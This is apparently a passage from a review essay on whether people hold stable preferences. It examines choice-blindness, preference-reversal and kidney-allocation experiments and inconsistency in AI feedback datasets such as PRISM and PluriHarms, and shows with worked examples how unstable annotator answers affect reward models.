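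Failing to notice a swap may only show poor memory or trust in the experimenter. Two later findings are better evidence that people construct preferences, because what people believed about their earlier answers affected what they went on to prefer. False beliefs about which face they had chosen influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

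Wu applied the method to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset of human judgements. After ten of the comparisons, the next page showed one response under a heading that identified it as the one the participant had chosen as better, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. None of the ten pages showed the other response or the original A and B labels.

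Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed without objecting, or worked it out later. AI raters sorted the justifications by which response they referred to, and Wu reports checking these classifications by hand:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
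|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the response she chose | 18 | 9% |
| Refers to the response she originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Refers to the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that the findings challenge the assumption that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states, and that participants who say nothing about a swap "produce the same corrupted training signal" whether or not they noticed it. This does not follow from the experiment. Participants made their choices before the swap, and a developer would have stored those choices as the training labels. The swap affected only the justification page, which most annotation tasks do not have. A participant could have chosen the better response for good reasons and then failed to notice the wrong text on the next page. Wu also flipped labels in a reward model's training data,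 but the resulting damage does not show how many of these 200 labels were wrong.

The justifications suggest that the unnoticed swaps were not all alike. In 69 cases, participants described the response they had really chosen, perhaps because they read the heading, skipped the text and wrote from memory. Wu treats these cases as a sign of implicit memory, which implies that participants remembered something of their original choice. Together with the 18 objections, at least 87 of the 200 justifications, or 43.5 percent, contain some trace of the real choice. Vague justifications such as "Good response. I like it" are not evidence either way, since someone could write them about a preference she has held for years.

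To find out whether the labels were unstable, a researcher would have to ask people to choose between the same pairs again. Wu did not do this, but lists it as a next step. The participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time, which is not much better than chance, but different people can disagree even if each of them has a firm preference.

The study is more informative about reasons. In 42 cases, participants justified their choice by pointing to something in the response they had rejected. One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one about the planet Venus. The swapped page showed the rejected reply, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A developer who saw only this comment could not tell that it was unrelated to the choice.

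More charitably, people may have treated the request as a question about the merits of the text in front of them. Most texts have some merits, and a person can describe them honestly even if she preferred another text. But the justification still does not explain the choice. Developers who collect written reasons alongside labels should not assume that the reasons produced the labels. Keeping both outputs on the screen while people write could reduce the risk, though an annotator who can see which output she chose may still invent a reason for it.

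### Plott's reply: people discover what they want

After failing to make reversals disappear, Plott offered a different defence of stable preferences, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but may not reveal them in an unfamiliar task, where biases can affect their answers. It attributes reversals to this inexperience and predicts that, with enough practice and incentive, people work out what they want and their choices become stable.

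Some evidence supports Plott. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a money pump on people whose choices conflicted with the prices they gave. People soon stopped contradicting themselves, and they also avoided the mistake in new tasks. Others found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied incentives, repetition and feedback, and found fewer reversals after repeated auctions.

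But avoiding a money pump requires only consistency. Someone who prefers the safer bet but prices the long shot higher can stop the losses by changing either answer. In the grizzly bear study, people mostly lowered their price for the long shot, which is some evidence that their choices were closer to what they wanted than their prices were. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that people rarely meet a money pump outside a confidence trick, so ordinary experience may not teach the same lesson.

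They tested a more ordinary kind of experience, in which 175 people bought and sold two bets over six rounds and learned the market price after each round. At the end, each person chose once between the two bets.

| People whose prices contradicted their choice | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: the opposite | 10 | 19 |
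| Buying: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: the opposite | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 when people were selling and from 49 to 53 when they were buying. People also usually demand more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it, and this anomaly did shrink over the six rounds. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people learned not to bid as if they were bargaining, but kept using the same shortcuts to value the bets. In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, Braga and Starmer (2005) similarly distinguish learning how an institution works from learning one's own tastes.

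Plott could reply that nobody played the bets until the end of the session, so people had no chance to learn what winning or losing was like. Six rounds may also be too few. But experience with the thing itself may not always help, since Ariely and colleagues found in their anchoring experiments that it did not reduce the effect. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three further studies showing that people sometimes do not know whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample.

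Markets can also produce agreement without revealing preferences people already held. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler held repeated auctions of coffee mugs among groups of ten people. When the second-highest bid set the price, the price was above most people's bids, and buyers raised their bids over time. Under the matching rule for sales, sellers lowered their demands, so the two sides moved closer together, as Plott would expect. But when the ninth-ranked bid or demand set the price, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised their demands. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the auction rule should not have determined which way they moved. Loomes and colleagues call this "shaping", which resembles anchoring on a market price.

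The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts his complaint that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes and treated rational choices as needing no explanation. Kahneman drew an analogy with vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distance correctly on a clear day. Similarly, someone who chooses consistently may be using the same shortcuts as someone who contradicts herself.

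Even if Plott is right, annotators may not get the experience his hypothesis requires. They judge a stream of new outputs without seeing a market price or taking a loss from which they could learn that they had made a mistake.

### Which preferences look ready-made?

People who give contradictory answers may still have an underlying preference. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing a prepaid one, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the lost cash, but those asked in the opposite order said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this to mean that they regarded one answer as more truly their own. But with the disease problem, people who saw that they had contradicted themselves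 were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer they meant. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have such steady views about which answers express their true selves.

Consistent choices alone are not a good test of a stable preference. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 127 people chose the safer bet all eight times, but 102 of them valued the long shot more when they used the slider. Familiarity with an item is not enough either, because the students in the anchoring experiment knew what a keyboard was but not what it was worth to them. They did seem to have a ranking, since nearly all of them put the keyboard above the trackball whatever their starting number.

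A person's ranking is more likely to have existed before the question if it stays the same when they answer in a different way. Rankings should often stay the same when one option is better on the feature that matters most and no worse on the others, because every strategy then leads to the same choice. People are more likely to be constructing an answer when they have to trade one quality against another or put a number on something they have never measured. An annotator who prefers a correct answer to an equally kind but incorrect one would probably do so in any format. If the incorrect answer is much kinder, she has to decide how much kindness is worth, and she may decide differently when rating the answers than when comparing them.

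## How consistent are people when AI researchers ask them twice?

AI feedback datasets seldom contain the same judgement by the same person twice, so researchers who want to know whether people's answers last have either run new experiments or searched existing data for accidental repeats. The most thorough experiments are about which patient should get a kidney when a hospital has one and several patients could use it. Some researchers want AI tools that help with such decisions to reflect what people think is right.

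In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online to choose between pairs of fictional patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices per session. Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of their features so that people were less likely to recognise a repeated pair and couldn't look consistent just by clicking on the same side.

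In their second, larger study, three of the six pairs were easy because one patient did better on nearly everything. The other three involved trade-offs. In one of these, an underweight patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The other patient was obese, had no dependants and had waited three years, but would gain twenty years of life and could work longer hours afterwards.

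### Scoring consistency

Boerstler and colleagues scored how stable a person's choices were on a pair of patients by counting how often she chose each one and dividing the larger count by the total. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten scored 80 percent.

| Pair in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
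| Easy, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested, second (described above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The score cannot fall below 50 percent, because it always uses the more frequent choice. Ten coin tosses usually split unevenly, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would average about 62 percent over ten showings. The second study showed each pair twice a session, or up to twenty times, and over twenty showings that average falls to about 59 percent. A score of 86 percent is about two-thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency. Someone with that score would give matching answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 76 percent of the time, which is near the bottom of the range for people choosing between gambles.

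People chose the underweight patient in 53 percent of answers on the second contested pair, close to what random choice would produce. But the average person made their own usual choice 86 percent of the time, so most of the split came from disagreement between people rather than from individuals changing their answers.

Some people were much more consistent than others. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four scored below 60 percent, about what random answering would produce. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

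The researchers recruited 82 people and excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers, which left these 52. Only 29 people gave all 600. The first study began with 30 people, of whom 17 finished and 19 were included in the analysis. People who keep coming back for two weeks are probably more conscientious than people who leave, so the scores may overstate how consistent people are. Some people may also have recognised a pair after seeing it many times and repeated their earlier answer from memory.

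### Haste, complexity or a close call

Boerstler and colleagues looked for the cause of the changes. Haste does not seem to explain them, because people took longer when they went against their usual choice on the second contested pair (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). Misclicks are also unlikely to explain much, since a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials.

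The number of differing features did not explain the pattern either. The patients differed on five features in both the first easy pair and the contested pairs, yet people's answers to that easy pair were 99 percent stable.

The best explanation for the inconsistency was that some decisions were close. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate a weight for each feature, then used the weights to score the two patients in each pair. On the contested pairs, people with a wider gap between the two scores chose more consistently, with a correlation of .43. This correlation may be slightly too high, because the repeated choices were also used to estimate the weights.

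In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with a better test of this explanation. They described each patient by eight features and fixed the difficulty of the six repeated pairs in advance. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder pairs, each patient had the advantage on two features, and the other four were equal or nearly so. In the last two pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features. People saw each pair twice a session, in up to five sessions about two days apart.

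On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and they were most stable on the two easiest pairs. This comparison does not depend on fitted weights. Here too, people who took longer to decide were slightly less stable.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. The results come from the 404, who saw each pair six to ten times. Choosing at random would give an average consistency of 62 to 66 percent, so even the least stable pair was well above chance.

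### Did their reasons change, or only their answers?

Someone may change her answer to a close case while still applying the same principles. To check whether the principles themselves changed, both teams also used the choices people made only once.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 choices in one session and another to her choices in a later session. They had both models predict her choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions matched, after allowing for chance:

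model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A score of 1 means the models always agree.

Boerstler and colleagues had used a simpler version without the correction for chance. In their second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of predictions, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But the comparison is uneven because each session model was trained on about 60 choices, while the models of different people were trained on all of each person's answers, up to 600 choices. Models trained on less data are less reliable, which by itself lowers the agreement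 between models of the same person.

Boerstler and colleagues partly dealt with this by simulating a person who followed a fixed rule without error. The models fitted to her separate sessions agreed 89 percent of the time, so 60 choices are too few to identify even a rule that never changes. For real people the figure was 80 percent, which the researchers took as evidence that people change how they decide. But someone who followed one rule and made occasional mistakes would also fall below 89 percent.

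A better test for drift is whether the disagreement grows with time, since random slips would not make it grow. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the interval between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −.12. Preferences seem to have drifted somewhat, but this explains little of the disagreement between sessions.

They then divided people at the median on both measures:

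| | Rules steadier | Rules less steady |
|---|---|---|
| Answers steadier | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less steady | 55 people | 153 people |

A neural network trained on part of a person's data and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both ways than for people who were steady in both. With a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some difference is inevitable because no model can predict random choices. A more revealing result is that, in three of four tests, a model trained on one session became less accurate for the least steady group as they made more choices after that session. Constant noise would make errors frequent but would not make them increase, although people becoming tired and careless could also produce this trend.

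People with steadier answers also came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, as Plott's hypothesis predicts, or they may have grown tired of reading eight lines about each patient. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right from the choices alone. The difference matters for deciding which answers an AI system should follow.

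Their account of the least steady group is weaker. They report that these people changed how much importance they gave to different features, and that the amount of change correlated with the session number at .74. But their measure of change is a running total, which can never go down. The total would also keep growing for someone who answered at random, because her fitted weights would vary from session to session.

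### Searching AI feedback for repeats

Participants in the kidney studies made moral choices that resemble AI annotation, but they weren't judging an AI model. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets of people's feedback on AI models.

One dataset was PRISM, built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). People chose their own topics and rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. The other dataset was *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026).

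Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted two prompts as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or at least 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it was about one standard deviation of the score differences within annotators.

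By this rule, 19.9 percent of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. These figures don't measure how often people contradict themselves about the same thing.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a named school recorded pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details it kept. People sensibly rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, but such differences still count towards the 35.7 percent.

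The other three pairs are more useful, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average ratings | Within 15 points | 16 to 30 points apart | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 63% | 14% | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 58% | 18% | 24% |

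People answered consistently about the obviously harmless request. For the app, the averages barely differed, so the wording did not push people in one direction, but more than a fifth of them moved up or down by over 30 points, which looks like uncertainty about a borderline case. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to technical phrasing, but one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so some people may have inferred different intentions.

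### The repeats in PRISM

According to an appendix, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator gave different scores to different replies, as she should have if one was better. When the researchers also required both replies to come from the same model, 44 pairs remained.

Another appendix reports a much higher rate, with 54.9 percent of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent at the same similarity threshold of 0.90. The rate is probably higher because most of these pairs are ratings of competing replies to an identical prompt. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, and the person rated their replies together. In every later turn, the person rated two replies from the model they had liked best. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more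 than half of their similar prompts, which seems to come from this larger count.

Even in some of the 44 strictest cases, the annotator may not have rated the same text at two different times. Kirk and colleagues limited replies to about 50 words, and two short replies from one model can easily be identical. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone thanking the AI for investment advice, which received scores of 100 and 50. The annotator more likely saw two copies on one screen than had the same exchange twice. Giving identical texts such different scores would still be odd, but it would not show that her view had changed.

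The greeting that received 10, 50 and 100 is a better example. No screen should have shown three replies from one model, so the annotator must have rated the greeting on at least two screens. She probably did so within a short time, because the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues also accept that a slider adds some noise, since placing a reply on a scale is harder than saying which of two is better.

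### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories. They called an answer a nonattitude if the content gave the annotator no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if she could reasonably judge the reply in several ways and might have used a different one each time. They counted answers that showed signs of confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, as measurement artefacts. The last category was genuine but unsettled preferences, and their only example of it was an annotator who gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

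Besides discarding nonattitudes and repairing faulty tasks, the researchers advise developers to ask better questions where people construct their preferences.

The researchers classified each case by considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgement conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Content | Nonattitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine, unsettled |
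|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used content to decide the category, so the close match between the two in the table mainly shows that they applied their rules consistently. They think the match also supports their classification. But a greeting was almost bound to count as a nonattitude, because they could not think of a reason to prefer one greeting to another, and a political reply was almost bound not to.

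Ghafouri and colleagues accept that researchers cannot infer an annotator's state of mind from the two scores alone. An annotator who gave 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, might have had no view, or she might have misread the reply once or moved the slider the wrong way. Conversely, someone might have no view about a political figure and answer only because the task required it, but under this scheme her scores would probably count as a constructed preference.

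The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common nonattitudes are, since consistent answers can be nonattitudes too. The 57 percent they classify as nonattitudes is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all PRISM ratings. Their broader argument is about value judgements, but only four of the cases concern ethics or politics, while 26 concern pleasantries or facts.

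### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's, and inconsistency and average severity had a correlation of −.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

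"Inconsistency" means something different here. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect in the same number of ratings drawn at random from all of hers. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

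But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompts within each theme to range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who carefully distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one will have more varied ratings than someone who rates every mention of self-harm 95, and so will score as less consistent by this measure.

Ratings near the top of the scale cause a related problem. Someone whose ratings average 90 out of 100 has little room to vary, so strict annotators may look consistent only because of the scale's upper limit. Dividing by the annotator's own overall variance helps if she rates everything high, but not if only her ratings for severe themes reach the limit.

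An invented example shows why. Two annotators rank ten prompts in the same order, and five of the prompts belong to a severe theme. The lenient annotator rates those five 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the rest 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The strict annotator would rate every prompt 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so the severe five get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100.

| | Average of all ten ratings | Variance within the severe theme | Variance of all ten | Ratio |
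|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 250 | 917 | 0.27 |
| Strict | 79 | 20 | 521 | 0.04 |

The strict annotator looks about seven times as consistent as the other, even though neither is answering at random and they agree on the order of the prompts. The example shows that a negative correlation could appear without any instability, but it does not show how much of the −.65 comes from this effect.

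The ratio varied more between themes (variance .036) than between annotators (.008), which also suggests that it depends heavily on the prompts. This would happen if some themes contained a wider range of prompts than others. The annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation.

The 18.6 percent is also hard to match with the details in the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, the result changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, which may be where the 18.6 percent comes from.

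Some verdicts would change whichever annotators the researchers removed, because a smaller group can easily reach a different verdict on a borderline prompt. PluriHarms has many borderline prompts because Li and colleagues aimed to put 64 percent of its prompts in the middle of the range. Removing a random half of the annotators for comparison would have shown how many of the 17 changes were related to consistency.

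Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would improve a reward model. In the abstract on the conference website, they are more cautious than in the paper's headline claims, and say that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". Their evidence supports that, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the assumption fails.

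### The same two replies, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes a small study in which people compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one of the replies drew on personal information about them. They could say that either reply was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

Ten people came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

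| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The remaining 32 percent includes switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. If there had been no such option and everyone had leaned equally strongly, 68 percent agreement would mean that people chose their preferred reply about 80 percent of the time. That is a little less stable than the contested kidney decisions in Boerstler's second study.

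Unfamiliarity with the topics does not easily explain the changes, since people were judging replies to their own questions. The researchers had also selected pairs of replies that differed substantially. Even so, about a quarter of the "much better" judgements changed within three days.

These percentages are rough because they come from only ten people. If strength of preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 73.9 and 58.6 percent would occur by chance about one time in six. The true uncertainty is greater, because that calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent even though each person made several of them. Even so, the researchers used only the 291 "much better" judgements to build and test their reward model.

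### Clear cases and close calls

People usually repeat their judgement when one option is clearly better and change it more often when the options are close. The kidney experiments provide strong evidence for this. The retest of AI replies and the three pairs of equivalent prompts are weaker evidence but consistent with it. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their verdict when asked again.

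People also disagree with each other more about close cases. In the kidney studies, individuals were least consistent on the pairs that divided people, and Li and colleagues found wider disagreement about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of their range than about harmless ones. A dataset that concentrates on controversial questions will therefore tend to contain more unstable answers than ordinary annotation would. This applies to both datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used, since Kirk and colleagues encouraged people to raise controversial subjects in some of their conversations.

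Boerstler and colleagues think asking once may be enough when the answer is likely to be clear. For a decision as serious as who gets a kidney, they advise repeating the difficult questions on different days. Developers cannot leave those questions out, because the answers show the most about where a person draws the line between two options.

We cannot tell from this pattern whether people have fixed preferences in close cases. It could result from noise around a fixed preference, or from people forming a new preference each time from reasons that sometimes conflict. Birnbaum's method could help separate noise from changes between sessions. It suits the kidney data because people in Boerstler's second study and in Keswani's saw each repeated pair twice in a session. But the stability scores in both studies combine all the showings, so they cannot be used to separate noise from changes between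 sessions.

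## What does a reward model learn from unstable answers?

A developer usually has one answer per comparison and cannot tell which answers would change next week. Three invented examples, all using the Bradley–Terry formula, show how much the reason an answer would change affects what a reward model learns from it.

### Random answers shrink the scores

Suppose output A is clearly better than output B, and people who judge the two choose A 90 percent of the time. If 30 percent of all answers are coin tosses instead, A's share is

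0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

A 90 percent share gives a score gap of 2.20 points and a 78 percent share gives 1.27, so the gap shrinks but A still scores higher. This holds for any pair, because coin tosses move every share towards one half but never past it.

More data therefore helps, but random answers greatly increase the amount needed. When answers split 60:40 between two outputs, about 65 independent answers give a 95 percent chance that the majority picks the better one. If 30 percent of answers are random, the split becomes 57:43 and the developer needs about 135 for the same chance.

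The learned ranking is less reliable if people guess more on some subjects than on others. Suppose nobody guesses about politeness, and 80 percent choose the politer output, a gap of 1.39. On harm, 60 percent of answers are random guesses, and the rest favor the safer output 90 percent of the time. The safer output's overall share is then 66 percent instead of 90, and its gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. A reward model that learned the two qualities separately and added them up would rank a polite, harmful reply above a rude, safe one. Enough direct comparisons between those two kinds of reply would correct the mistake. Uneven noise is a realistic worry, because people's answers in the kidney studies were less steady on contested pairs.

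### Answers that follow a cue can reverse the order

Now suppose that the better of two outputs is also the shorter one. People who judge them prefer it 60:40. The other 30 percent of answers come from people who skim, and they pick the longer output four times in five. The better output's share is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

The reward model will give the worse output the higher score, and more data will make this more likely. The worse output scores higher about two times in three with 100 answers, about nine times in ten with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

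The cue reverses close preferences most easily. It reverses a 60:40 preference once it determines more than a quarter of the answers, but it would have to determine more than 57 percent to reverse a 90:10 preference.

Randomising which side each output appears on keeps a habit of clicking left from biasing the ranking, but length is harder to randomise because it is part of the output.

### One split, several explanations

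Very different groups of people can produce the same 60:40 split:

| Who is answering | Share choosing A | Same answer if asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 52% |
| 20 percent always choose A, 80 percent guess | 60% | 60% |
| 60 percent always choose A, 40 percent always choose B | 60% | 100% |

The formula scores A 0.41 points above B in every row. Nobody in the second row prefers B, but 40 percent of people in the third row do, and the reward model will score A higher despite their preference. One answer from each person is not enough to tell these groups apart.

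Asking twice distinguishes these three rows but would not distinguish every possibility, just as three interviews could not distinguish the two imaginary publics described earlier.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, describes methods that sort annotators into hidden groups and train a separate model for each, though choices between two outputs may not be enough to identify the groups. To handle unstable answers, these methods would also need to allow for a group with no preference. Otherwise they will assign a preference to annotators who are only guessing.

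### Averaging over what nobody recorded

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who the annotator is, what instructions she had, what day it is and any momentary error. Whichever reason happened to come to her mind as she answered also fits the definition.

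Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model provably ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against other outputs drawn at random from the whole set. The rule reflects how often people prefer an output, but not how strongly.

Often this makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches people's average valuation of the outputs if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every output independently. It can go wrong when one output divides people more than another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two groups:

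| | Value to 90 percent of people | Value to 10 percent of people | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second response | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the large group chooses the second response 62 percent of the time, and the small group, the tenth of people who find it offensive, almost never chooses it. The second response therefore wins 56 percent of comparisons overall, even though its average value is lower than the first's.

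The ranking can also depend on which other outputs are in the dataset. In another example from the same paper, two equally large groups disagree about responses A and B. The first group values A at 6 and B at 1, and the second values A at 3 and B at 9. B ranks narrowly higher. The developer then adds response C, which both groups value at 2. Both groups usually prefer A to C, but the first group usually prefers C to B. A now has the higher Borda count, 0.62 against 0.55, although nobody's preferences have changed.

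The paper is about direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. Numerical ratings could reveal it if people reported their values accurately on a common scale, but the experiments on preference reversals give reason to doubt that they would. The average also may not be the right target, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

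Their remedy is a reward model that gives each output a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they trained it without labels showing which criterion applied. One version attributed 53 percent of the variation in scores to the outputs themselves and the rest to hidden context. That figure rose to 89 percent when they trained it on one half alone and 77 percent on the other, so the method had detected the mixture.

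They then ranked outputs by the bottom of the range. This cautious ranking penalises outputs on which the two standards conflict. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25 percent of the time. The best model with cautious ranking did so 13 percent of the time and was only two points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Without cautious ranking, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32 percent. The method may work less well on unstable answers, because one annotator's changing thoughts are harder to detect in the data than two conflicting sets of instructions.

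### Did she want it, or was it a mistake?

The example about length assumed that people who pick the longer output are making a mistake, but they may like long answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even if we know exactly what a person would do in every situation.

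We can divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. For example, we could suppose that she wants nothing and acts out of blind habit, that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, or that she wants the opposite and always fails. All three accounts make the same predictions, so more observations cannot help us choose between them.

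Scientists often handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any account could be. They also show that reversing both parts of a sensible account, so that the person wants the opposite things and acts against those wants, gives an account that is about as simple as the original.

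A weaker step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the claim that the sensible account is clearly more complex than the absurd ones. They support it with informal reasoning and call it a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it. The reversed account is harder to dismiss, because the sensible one is at best only slightly simpler.

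Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that an AI system would need some too.

In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. Watching what she does when she knows his cards helps only if we assume she then acts on what she wants.

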